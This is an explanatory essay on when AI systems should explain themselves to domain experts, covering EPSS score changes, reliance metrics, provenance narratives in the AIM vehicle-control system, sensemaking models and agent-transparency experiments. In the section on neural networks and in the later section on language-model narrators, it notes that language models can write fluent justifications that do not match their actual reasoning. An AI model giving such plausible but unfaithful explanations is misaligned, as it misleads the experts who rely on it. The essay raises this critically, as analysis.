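# When an AI system should explain itself to a domain expert: human-AI partnerships over large, changing data

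## The partnership, the data and the kinds of explanation

In a human-AI partnership, an AI system processes data and proposes outputs, and a person interprets them and decides. That person is usually a domain expert, such as an intelligence analyst, a pilot or a physician, who knows the subject of the decision but not necessarily how the AI works. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked how much of its process such a system should show the expert, and when. The question is harder when there is too much data for anyone to read and the data keeps changing.

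### A score that changed overnight

Security teams cannot repair every software flaw at once, so many of them rank flaws with a public forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, publishes it. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the score is the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The score for one flaw, CVE-2026-5849, rose from 0.08% on 14 June 2026 to 0.63% the next day, according to the history in cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5849*, a page of a third-party tracker. An analyst who knew that her organisation ran the software, and saw a score nearly eight times the previous day's, would have to decide whether to drop other work to patch it.

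Someone may have published attack code overnight, or the score may have changed without any outside event. The tracker lists dates and scores but no causes. Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, had announced in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 would replace version 4 on 15 June. Another flaw's score jumped the same day, from 0.04% to 0.71%, as cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* records. The new model is therefore the likely cause of both jumps, though this is an inference from the shared date.

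Version 5 forecasts better than version 4 by its maker's own measure, scoring 0.633 against 0.514 on the same data, where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. Empirical Security also improved the component that finds published exploit code, so the rise from 0.08% to 0.63% could reflect code that version 4 had missed for weeks. The rise is poor evidence that anything happened overnight, but 0.63% is still probably the better estimate. It is also still low, at about six chances in a thousand.

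### What the expert can no longer do

The first version of EPSS had 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. An analyst who doubted a score could recompute it. Version 2 had over 1,000 variables, and version 5 covers more than 318,000 flaws. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports a forecast that works out to about 180 new flaws a day. Old records change as well. In its *Threat Intelligence Newsletter May 2026* (2026), the security vendor vFeed counted 48,648 modified records and 5,664 new ones in April. April was exceptional, though, and March had only 4,551 modified records.

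So the system does the reading, and the analyst answers the questions that the system has no data on. FIRST states that the score doesn't account for the organisation's own environment, the protections already in place or the damage that an attack would do. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw should override the score.

Changing data also makes it hard for the analyst to tell why a score has changed. FIRST recalculates scores every day but replaces the model far less often, and it attributes most changes in a score to new intelligence about the flaw. The score for CVE-2026-5849 had already changed three times in May, to 0.20%, to 0.30% and back to 0.08%, while version 4 was still running. New data presumably caused those changes and a new model caused the one in June, but all four look alike on a screen. The analyst cannot trace the cause either. In answers dating from version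 3, FIRST explains that it does not share the underlying data, model or code, partly because commercial partners asked it not to share their data.

People cope with systems they can't inspect by learning when those systems tend to be right. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, write this mental model as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which records whether the person trusts the AI's answer for each input x. Users build this model over many interactions, and an update can make it inaccurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update may improve a system overall but perform worse for individual users, and that keeping the new version compatible with the old one reduces its accuracy. Suppose the analyst's team looks at any flaw above 0.5% the same day. Both flaws crossed that line on 15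 June, possibly without either becoming more dangerous.

### Output, explanation, context and confidence

The *output* in this case is the figure 0.63%. An *explanation* is information about why the system produced it: for instance, that the availability of exploit code and the type of weakness raised the score. *Context* means the surrounding facts that tell the analyst what the figure signifies, such as the change of model, the age of the data and the systems that depend on the software. (A provenance record, which logs the data, processing steps and people behind an output, can supply part of it.)

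FIRST publishes each score with its percentile, the share of flaws that score the same or lower. If version 5 had lifted most scores together, this flaw's percentile would hardly have moved, so a large rise in the percentile would suggest a cause specific to this flaw.

*Confidence information* is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Here it is easy to confuse with the output itself, because the 0.63% forecast about attackers is also a probability. Confidence information would describe how reliable that forecast is, such as a range from 0.2% to 2% or a warning that the training data contained few flaws of this kind.

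One of these kinds of explanation can't replace another. A complete list of the variables behind 0.63%, with their weights, might not tell the analyst that the model had changed, and a one-line notice of the change would have helped her more. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a theory by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that accounts for this. In his theory, an explanation always answers a question about why one possibility occurred rather than another. The analyst wants to know why the score is 0.63% today rather than 0.08%, as it was yesterday, and an account of today's score alone doesn't answer that question.

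More broadly, she needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. She perceives the jump without help, but if she takes it for a sign of new attack code, she misunderstands it and wrongly projects that attacks will follow within days. An explanation or piece of context is worth her time to the extent that it corrects such a misreading.

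### One output or the whole system, before the decision or after it

A *local* explanation concerns a single output, and a *global* explanation concerns how the system works in general. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), from the policy research body Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), compares global documentation to the leaflet in a medicine box. Its example of someone who needs a local explanation is a bank officer who must understand why a system flagged a customer for money laundering before reporting them to the authorities.

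When EPSS users ask why a particular score is higher or lower than they expected, FIRST gives a global answer to a local question. It replies that any model gives results based on averages, and concedes that this answer is "probably less satisfying". There is some evidence that the two kinds of explanation have different effects. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports research by Lamia Alam on a simulated diagnosis system, in which local justifications raised users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgements of how well they understood the system.

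Timing matters too. CERRE separates explanations by when they arrive, and the same analyst could need one at each point:

- Before the decision she has to choose whether to patch, probably within minutes, so an explanation has to be short and bear on that choice.
- During an automated process, for instance while software installs patches by itself and she supervises, she needs only enough to see that it is working properly and to stop it if it is not.
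- After the decision there is more time and often a different reader. If attackers exploit the flaw in July, an investigator will want the score as it stood on 15 June, the model version and the reasons for leaving the flaw alone.

In Alam's research, as Mueller and colleagues describe it, explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. An overnight jump in a score is such a point. However, trust and satisfaction are not the same as better decisions. A system over-explains when its explanations take more time and attention than their benefit to the decision justifies, and under-explains when it omits what the expert needs to interpret or check the output.

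### Why more trust is not better performance

An expert can accept or reject the AI's advice, which may be right or wrong. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are good outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, and distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude rather than a behavior.

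Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 75 of them. Three invented experts use it.

| Expert | Accepts right advice | Rejects right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| Selective | 72 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 89 |
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The indiscriminate and the selective expert both accept advice 80 times, so by that count they rely on the system equally, but their results differ by 24 cases. The expert who accepts everything relies on the system most and gets 75 cases right, as many as the system would alone.

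Two rates distinguish these experts better than any count of acceptances. The *hit rate* is the share of right advice that a person accepts. It is 80% (60 of 75) for the indiscriminate expert and 96% (72 of 75) for the selective one. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects. It is 20% (5 of 25) for the indiscriminate expert and 68% (17 of 25) for the selective one. More trust alone tends to raise the hit rate and lower the correct rejection rate. Someone who gets better at telling right advice from wrong can raise one rate without lowering the other.

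The accuracy of people's final decisions can vary widely depending on which AI advice they override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) includes a calculation for a system that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its mistakes and 33.3% if they override only correct advice.

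Real participants can move towards simply accepting an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 lay people, excluding professional car dealers and appraisers, whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. This second group accepted right advice more often than the first, 77.4% of the time against 67.8%. It rejected wrong advice less often, 35.4% against 43.8%, although responses to wrong advice did not differ detectably across the experiment's four groups. Correct decisions were higher in the second group, at 66.9% against 61.8%, but still below the 75% that accepting every piece of advice would have scored.

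The table treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, though few security teams would. It also doesn't show whether the advice changed anything, since an expert who had already reached the right answer counts as a success without relying on the system. Many experimenters therefore record a first judgement before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ, and measures whether people switched to the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Whichever count they use, experimenters have mostly studied people who aren't domain experts. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers.

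### From WHY and HOW to explanations of anything

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies hand-written if-then rules) that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, she could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These traces showed the real computation but could still fail as explanations. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, observed in 1983 that its rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) recounts that rule sets also grew too complex for users to follow. In 1991, William Swartout and colleagues developed a framework for explainable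 expert systems under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Neural networks learn from data and have no such rules to display. In 2016 DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme, which sought machine-learning systems that people could understand and trust to the right degree. Beaudouin and colleagues date the wider revival to the same year and also credit the EU's data protection regulation and industrial firms that were building safety-critical systems. Much of the new work explained outputs after the fact, for example with heat maps of the image regions that most affected a classification. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish a faithful explanation, which follows the system's actual logic, from a justification, which gives the user reasons to accept the output and may be unrelated to that logic. Language models can easily write a fluent justification for any output, right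 or wrong. Had the analyst asked one why the score rose, she might well have got a plausible paragraph about exploit code whether or not any existed.

### Four views

Designers and researchers disagree about what she should have seen on 15 June. Some would start with the context, telling her where the figure came from, what had changed since the day before and what depended on it. Others would show the system's reasoning with every output, so that she could routinely follow and check it. A third group would give an explanation only when she asked for one or when the system's rules identified a case that needed one. Others would have the system present the evidence for and against each possibility, rather than justify a single answer, and leave the conclusion to her.

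## Setting the context first: where an output came from and what it changes

Those who would start with context still want the system to explain its reasoning, but they argue that an expert can't judge the reasons until she knows what situation they apply to. In their view, the same output, with the same reasons, can call for opposite decisions in different circumstances, and an explanation of the output alone doesn't show her which circumstances she is in.

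### The same flag in two stretches of sea

In an invented example, a detector scans images of 10,000 ships and flags the ones that may be smuggling. It flags 95% of the smuggling ships (its sensitivity) and 2% of the others (its false alarm rate). The share of flagged ships that are smuggling depends heavily on how many smugglers are among the 10,000.

| | Quiet sea: 10 ships of interest | Busy sea: 1,000 ships of interest |
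|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 9.5 | 950 |
| False flags | 199.8 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 84% |
| Ships of interest missed | 0.5 | 50 |

A flag in the quiet sea is almost certainly a false alarm, while one in the busy sea is probably right. Both flags could come with the same accurate explanation, for instance that the ship has switched off its transponder and is loitering near a known transfer point.

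Bayes' theorem explains the difference. Each flag multiplies the odds that a ship is of interest by 47.5, which is 95% divided by 2%. In the quiet sea, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 21. In the busy sea, they start at 1 to 9 and rise to a little over 5 to 1. An explanation of the flag covers the 47.5 but not the starting odds, which come from other information, such as recent seizures or a tip from a port. With this detector, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 206 of the 10,000 ships are of interest.

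Context also changes what a missing flag means. An analyst who learns that smuggling has surged should trust the flags more, but she should also worry about the 50 smugglers the detector missed.

The designer could give the detector the base rate (the share of ships that are of interest) and have it print 4.5% or 84%. That would help by moving some of the context into the output, but the figure would depend on an estimate that goes out of date when smugglers change their routes. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, warns in *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) that a model built on data from one time may not give relevant outputs later. The analyst would still need to know which estimate the detector used and how old it was. The example also assumes that the 95% and the 2% hold in both seas, and in practice they might not.

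An expert may already know the context that the arithmetic depends on. Someone who has watched one strait for ten years probably has a fair idea of how much smuggling goes on there. A system's help with context is most useful where the situation changes faster than the expert can follow.

### One operator and more than a dozen vehicles

Command of unmanned vehicles is a case of this kind. Traditionally, a whole team controlled one vehicle remotely. An international team developed Allied IMPACT (AIM) so that a single operator could supervise over a dozen different autonomous vehicles. Steven Wark, Marcin Nowina-Krowicki, Crisrael Lucero and Douglas Lange, of Australian and US defence laboratories, described AIM, their system, in "But Why? Generating Narratives Using Provenance", a paper in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop at the Australian conference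 OzCHI.

Unlike a team that flies one aircraft, a single operator with a dozen vehicles doesn't know what each one is doing and why, and the software between her and the vehicles makes it harder to find out. In AIM, a change in one piece of information can alter the combined picture on her display, the limits on what the vehicles may do, the tasks she can give them and the outcomes the system predicts for those tasks. She may notice only the last effect in the chain, possibly while dealing with a different vehicle elsewhere.

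If the system then gives its reason, for example that the threat near the vehicle has risen, she has to remember which vehicle this is, what it was doing and what the threat was before. Wark and his co-authors therefore argue that the system must set the context as well as explain its reasoning, especially when several changes arrive together. They do this with a record of where everything came from and a short story that software builds from the record.

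### Entities, activities and agents

The record follows PROV, a standard way of describing provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its data model, which has three core types:

- An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects, in the summary by Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. AIM's entities are reports, assessments and tasks.
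- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Combining two sensor reports into one is an activity.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In AIM an agent can be a person, a vehicle or a software component.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", an updated report counts as a new entity, and the record keeps both versions and a link between them. PROV names the links as well as the things they connect. The main links are below, with invented examples.

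| PROV relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity | The threat assessment used version 2 of a report |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to an activity | The assessment process produced a new threat level |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to another entity | Version 2 of the report grew out of version 1 |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to an agent | The assessment software ran the process |
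| wasAttributedTo | an entity to an agent | An intelligence officer wrote version 2 |

Each relation points backwards in time, from a product to whatever went into it. A program follows these relations to find the causes of an output, and follows them in reverse to find the consequences of an input.

AIM's components communicate through a central messaging hub, and a recorder attached to the hub turns their messages into PROV records. Nobody has to map all the dependencies beforehand, which is a considerable advantage when many organisations build the parts. However, the recorder does not capture anything that happens outside the hub, such as a decision two officers make by telephone.

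### From a report to a vehicle, and back

The OzCHI paper's test case starts with an update to an intelligence report and ends with a suggestion that the operator reassess an air vehicle's task. The steps below follow that sequence, but their details are invented.

1. An unmanned aircraft, UAV 3, is watching a bay because a report from 09:00 places a suspect boat there.
2. At 09:40 an intelligence officer sends an update. The boat left at about 09:20 and may have armed men aboard. The recorder stores the update as a new entity that derives from the first report.
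3. Assessment software uses the update and produces a new assessment, with a higher threat and an uncertain position.
4. Planning software compares the new assessment with UAV 3's task and finds that the task depended on the boat being in the bay.
5. The planning software creates a reassessment task, and the system notifies the operator.

The operator has been busy with two vehicles in the north and first hears of this at step 5. When she asks why, the system starts from the reassessment task and works back. The comparison in step 4 produced the task. The comparison used the new assessment, the assessment used the 09:40 update, and the update derived from the 09:00 report. At that last link she can see what changed: the boat has left.

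She can also ask what else the change affects. If the system had set a no-go area for a second vehicle around the boat's 09:00 position, a search forward from the old report would find that area. An explanation of UAV 3's task alone would not have included it.

A companion abstract, *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (Nowina-Krowicki, Argent and colleagues, 2018), describes a case in which the system acted before it explained. An aircraft shadowing a suspected hostile platform began to move out of communications range. A policy checker detected the coming violation and raised an alert. A plan monitor responded by requesting a communications relay, and a task manager called up an automated plan to provide one. The system then took another vehicle off its background task to act as the relay.

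To the operator, a vehicle that had nothing to do with the pursuit has just changed its task. Telling her that the task manager assigned it to a relay would be true but not very informative. She needs to know that a different aircraft was about to lose contact, which is several links back in the record. The case for context is quite strong here because each component had a sensible reason for what it did, but no single reason would have explained the whole sequence.

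### Turning the record into a story

A provenance graph for even a small event is too tangled to read quickly. AIM turns it into a narrative using Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which linguists developed in the 1980s to describe how the parts of a text relate to each other. In RST, a *nucleus* carries the main point, and *satellites* support it in ways that RST names. A satellite can have its own satellites, so a whole text forms a tree.

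Software first maps the PROV record to such a tree. It starts from one agent or entity, such as the reassessment task, and follows the links outwards. Each further level of the tree holds more about the people, programs and data that influenced the starting point. AIM uses five satellite relations, which also determine the order of the story. With "UAV 3's task needs reassessment" as the nucleus, they might contribute the following (the sentences are invented):

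- Preparation: "This concerns UAV 3, in the southern bay."
- Background: "It has been watching a boat that was at anchor there at 09:00."
- Elaboration: "An update at 09:40 put the boat's departure at about 09:20."
- Continuation: "The threat assessment rose as a result."
- Conclusion: "UAV 3 may now be watching an empty bay."

The preparation and the background contain no reasoning. They are there to remind the operator which vehicle and mission the rest is about.

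In a second stage, the system prunes the tree and presents it. AIM keeps a model of what the operator probably needs to know, how she has used the narrative system before, and how heavy her workload is. If she was looking at UAV 3 a minute ago, it could drop the preparation and the background. If she is very busy, it could also drop the continuation. The story stays coherent because every remaining sentence still connects to another.

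In the first version, a table showed the timeline of activities while a virtual human narrated them and a map highlighted the places involved. AIM notifies the operator that something has changed and that a narrative is available, but starts the narration only when she asks, since she may be handling several events at once. Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues concede that conventional displays may work best for people who already know the context, and write that the narrative should ideally shrink to such a display as the operator catches up.

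### What the trials measured

The OzCHI paper demonstrates a system but reports no user test, so it does not show whether the narratives helped operators understand more or make better decisions. The paper states that the approach can readily be extended to other fields where experts work with large, changing data. This is plausible because nothing in PROV is specific to vehicles.

A larger evaluation took place in November 2018 at Jervis Bay, Australia, during the Autonomous Warrior exercise. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) report it in a set of slides, *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*. Seven subject-matter experts from Australia, Britain, the United States and Canada watched and rated an experienced AIM operator in six live trials, and operated the system themselves in seven hour-long simulated trials of 35 tasks each.

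One operator managed 17 vehicles, six of them real. Mission completeness averaged over 92%, and responding to an intruder took about 100 seconds on average. The experts rated their situation awareness as high overall and their workload as acceptable, although they dropped some less valuable tasks. Their trust in the system varied, which the presenters attributed to the system's immaturity or to gaps in the experts' understanding of it.

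These are good results for AIM as a whole, and it counts in their favour that the participants were domain experts. They say little about the narratives, however. AIM had 22 components, and the narrative system was only one of them. The slides report no comparison between operators who had the narratives and operators who didn't, so the high situation awareness could as easily have come from the maps. The people who built AIM also took part in evaluating it. (Experiments on the earlier IMPACT interface did compare versions of a display, but they varied how much of the system's reasoning it showed.)

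The same Australian group then built an interactive timeline, described in *Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust* (Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues, 2019). They call this work preliminary and say they kept the first demonstration simple to avoid problems of scale. They report no user test of the timeline either, so it remains unknown whether these narratives improve an operator's decisions.

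### What the listener wants to do

AIM's designers treat context as something software can mostly recover from records. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021) argues that what counts as context depends on what the listener knows and wants to do. On this view, AIM's approach leaves out the listener's side of the exchange. The University of Birmingham group wrote the report for CREST, which is partly funded by the UK's security and intelligence agencies.

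They start from the data-frame model of sensemaking, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out in 2007. Sensemaking is the effort to understand a situation that is ambiguous or still developing. In the model, people fit data into a *frame*, such as a story, a map or a plan. The frame guides which data they notice, and data that don't fit may lead them to extend, question or replace the frame. UAV 3's operator has a frame in which the boat is at anchor. If she hears only that the threat in the south has risen, she may fit that into the old frame and picture a second boat approaching the bay.

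Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, turn this into a framework. A situation is a set of features. The explainer and the listener each attend to some of them, and the features a person attends to make up her *situation model*. Each also has a definition of *relevance*, meaning a rationale for attending to those features and not others. Besides single features, relevance can take three forms, as CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* sets out:

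- A *cluster* is a group of features that typically occur together, such as a silent transponder, darkness and a known transfer point.
- A *belief* gives a reason why the cluster occurs. Smugglers switch off transponders to avoid patrols.
- A *policy* justifies the belief and connects it to an action, such as sending an aircraft to look.

An explanation works when the explainer's and listener's situation models and definitions of relevance overlap enough for the listener to continue, and often to act. Either person can try to bring these closer together or challenge them. The explainer can point to a feature or give the rationale for it, and the listener can dispute the feature or ask what would follow without it.

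An exercise for intelligence analysts shows how people can see the same features and still disagree. The evidence mentions boxes that travel by yacht and van. One item refers to machine parts, another to electricals and another to shoeboxes of white powder. One analyst may infer that these are all the same boxes and that the innocent descriptions are lies. She can show a colleague every relevant word and still not convey this, because the inference depends on a belief that isn't in the text. The colleague also needs some geography to see the connection, such as the fact that a road links Exmouth to Leeds. If software only highlights the important words in a document, the analyst still has to supply the belief.

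According to Baber and colleagues, much of what passes for explanation in AI covers only where an output came from. They discuss a financial trading display that lists the features behind an alert but gives the trader no way to question why those features should matter. In a shorter article for CREST, Baber argues that an explanation should also cover consequences. He proposes that it answer "why are you telling me that?" and that the system discuss the available options and predict the outcome of each.

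The 2021 report's guidelines follow from this. An explanation should include relevant causes and features, suit its audience, involve the listener and, where necessary, give her something to act on. The 2022 paper adds that the system should make clear whether it is offering a cluster, a belief or a policy, and let the listener challenge it with counter-examples. AIM's narratives meet some of these guidelines, since they trace causes and adapt to the operator. The OzCHI paper describes ways for her to learn how an assessment came about, but no way to dispute it.

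The evidence for the framework is thin, but one experiment fits it. Morar and Baber had people manage motorway traffic with a computer that recommended actions and was sometimes wrong. Baber and colleagues, who summarise the experiment in the 2022 paper, do not say how many people took part or whether they were traffic controllers or students. Participants often failed to notice that the computer's answer referred to a different slip road from theirs. They also missed cases where it had misread a graph, especially when it had the wrong road as well. A fuller explanation might not have helped someone who hadn't noticed that the computer was referring to another road.

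Baber's article for CREST also reports modelling which found that, with no other source of information, it is best to accept an AI system's recommendation only when the system's confidence exceeds 94%. That would rule out even the flags in the busy sea, which are right 84% of the time. It shouldn't be a general rule, because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and sending a patrol boat to look at a ship may do little harm. The condition about other sources is more useful than the 94% threshold, because an expert who knows the context has another source and can sensibly act on a less certain output than someone who has only a confidence figure.

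### How a story can steer

A narrative has to leave things out, and whoever chooses what to omit can influence the operator's decision. The same record could support two stories about UAV 3. In one, a boat with armed men has slipped away while the aircraft watches an empty bay. In the other, a single unconfirmed update suggests that the boat may have moved. An operator who hears the first story will probably redirect the aircraft sooner.

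Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They accept that cutting a large record heavily enough to fit the time available may remove details the user needs to trust the result to the right degree. The structure of the tree may make this worse. Each level further from the nucleus holds influences from further back in the chain, so the original source of a report tends to sit at the outer edge. A program that pruned by distance from the nucleus would remove the source first, even though experts often most want to know whether a claim rests on one informant or five.

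The style of delivery can also influence the operator. AIM's designers propose that the virtual narrator use its behaviour to manage the operator's trust and to convey uncertainty and urgency. This could express uncertainty quickly and naturally, but if the system has misjudged that uncertainty, the narrator will convey urgency about an output that is wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues' timeline is a partial remedy. It opens collapsed, showing the people involved. The user can click on one of their activities to see the systems behind it, and click again to see the messages. She can reach everything the recorder captured, but she has to suspect a gap before she looks for it. A safer design would probably exempt a few facts from pruning, such as the number of independent sources, the age of the newest one and any report that contradicts the story.

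### An accurate record of a false report

A complete record can contain false information. If the intelligence officer had mistaken one boat for another at 09:40, the record would still show correctly who sent the update, when it arrived and which assessment used it, but UAV 3 would follow the wrong boat.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works relevant to tracing what language-model agents (programs in which a language model plans, searches and uses tools) do. They distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. PROV's core relations record influence. "Used" means that an activity consumed an entity, whether or not the entity justified the result, and none of the core relations means "supports" or "contradicts". A designer has to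 add those relations, and someone then has to judge when they apply.

Someone might also alter the record itself. Wang and colleagues found few reports of traces that would reveal tampering, though they caution that their selection isn't exhaustive and that 17 of the 71 works had not been peer-reviewed.

Errors can also enter when a machine reads a source. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns documents into a graph of statements and a program then queries the graph. The query may run correctly and still give a wrong answer because the model misread a sentence when it built the graph. The system links each answer to the statements that contributed to it, and those statements to the original text, so a user can find the misreading by following the links and checking the text herself.

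Despite these serious limits, provenance can still help with a bad source. The links show when two reports that seem to confirm each other both derive from a third. A record also shows how old a source is, which matters a great deal when stale data could direct a weapon at the wrong target. Once someone discovers that the 09:40 update was wrong, a forward search finds every assessment and task that depended on it.

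A keynote at WEBIST (2020), a conference on web technologies, quoted guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that PROV can help to automate explanations of "the pipeline around an AI model". PROV does not explain what happens inside the model. If AIM's assessment software had weighed good reports badly, the record would show only its inputs and output, so the operator would need an explanation of the software's reasoning.

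### Language models as narrators

AIM filled in templates, which limited its stories to what the record contained. A language model can write a more natural account and answer follow-up questions. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models this way to help people see why a recommendation makes sense in their own setting. The healthcare professionals in the study consistently preferred explanations that fitted the context over technical detail about the system. This preference doesn't show whether the explanations would lead to better decisions.

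Their own example shows the risk. A hospital system recommends a lower dose of a patient's blood-pressure medicine. A conventional explanation scores each input's contribution: +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood-pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. Their alternative is a sentence explaining that the readings have been good for a month and the kidney tests show some decline. A doctor would surely find the sentence easier to use.

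The sentence doesn't match the scores, however. If a positive score favours a lower dose, the blood-pressure readings counted against the recommendation, although the sentence gives them as a reason for it. If a positive score favours a higher dose, the kidney tests have the wrong sign. The sentence also omits age, which has the second-largest score. The example is only an illustration, and Meske and colleagues probably didn't expect anyone to check the signs. But a doctor who saw the sentence without the scores couldn't have noticed these problems.

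One approach is to avoid language models, as Bertini, Dal Palù and colleagues (2025) do in *Data2Concept2Text*. They use explicit rules to describe data in ordinary language because they regard language models as black boxes that reduce trustworthiness. Another approach is to let the model write but tie its claims to evidence, as *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) does for formal arguments in certification. Its PROV record lets an auditor find which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted it and who approved or changed it. A reader can then check the claims one at a time, though they can still be wrong.

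Such records help only if they contain the answers to the expert's questions. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) makes this a design rule for clinical language models, and one of its sample questions is which change between two versions of a model made it perform worse. The security analyst faced a similar question on 15 June.

The expert's part in the partnership is harder to record. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent people's corrections, the suggestions they reject or the checks they make. UAV 3's operator might reject the reassessment because she has heard over the radio that the boat is back in the bay. Unless the designers have provided a way to record her reason, whoever takes over will find the system's suggestion in the record but not why she rejected it.

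## Showing the reasoning every time

A provenance record can show UAV 3's operator which reports went into a threat assessment, but not whether the software weighed them sensibly. Some designers would therefore keep the system's reasoning on her screen with every output, whether or not she asks for it.

Their best argument is that an operator asks for an explanation when something looks odd, but a bad recommendation can look ordinary. Suppose a planner recommends the aircraft with the earliest predicted arrival at a search area, but the prediction leaves out a storm on the way. The aircraft is a reasonable choice and the arrival time is plausible, so the operator has no reason to ask about the weather. If every recommendation listed the conditions the planner had used, she could notice that the storm was missing.

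A planner can also calculate correctly and still solve the wrong problem. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of US military research, gives the example of an agent (an AI system that plans or acts) whose plan satisfies three constraints. If the agent shows these constraints, the operator, who may know from an intelligence report that the third no longer matters, can tell it to ignore that one. If she saw only the plan, she might not realise that a better one was available.

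### The transparency model

Many of the experiments in which an agent always shows its reasoning use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness has three parts, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting (predicting what comes next). In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what an agent would have to display for an operator to do all three for the agent's behaviour.

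The example below uses one invented mission to show several of the display designs they describe. A planner proposes sending vehicle 2 to inspect a boat at night, although vehicle 1 could get there sooner.

- **Level 1, goals and actions.** A dashed line on the map runs from vehicle 2 to the boat, and becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. She can see what the agent intends to do, but not why.
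- **Level 2, reasoning.** The size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. Vehicle 1 has a large but faint icon because it has no night camera. A row of blocks shows how much fuel each plan would use, with a red line where the vehicle must refuel.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes.** The display predicts that vehicle 2 will arrive at 21:40 and has an 80% chance of identifying the boat.
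- **Uncertainty.** The 80% could be anything from 60% to 90%, because the wind forecast is six hours old. Chen and colleagues made uncertainty part of Level 3, but some later experiments added it separately.

If a technician had fitted a night camera to vehicle 1 that morning, the operator could tell from the faint icon, but not from the dashed line alone, that the planner's information was out of date.

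The levels are different kinds of information, and an operator doesn't always need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, she may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, which leaves out the reasoning.

They also wanted a transparent display to help people accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. They didn't expect it to raise trust in general, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expected extra information to mean extra work for the operator, although a display could offset some of this by doing calculations for her.

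In the 2018 review's version of the model, the operator also shares her own goals and reasoning with the agent. UAV 3's operator could then tell the system that the boat was back in the bay, and the system could plan accordingly.

### Experiments at the Army Research Laboratory

IMPACT, the US project that preceded Allied IMPACT, developed an agent that recommends plans for a team of unmanned vehicles. Researchers tested versions of the agent's display on college students, using a simulated agent that offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission.

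In the first study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels with uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, students performed best with the fullest display, and were also best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

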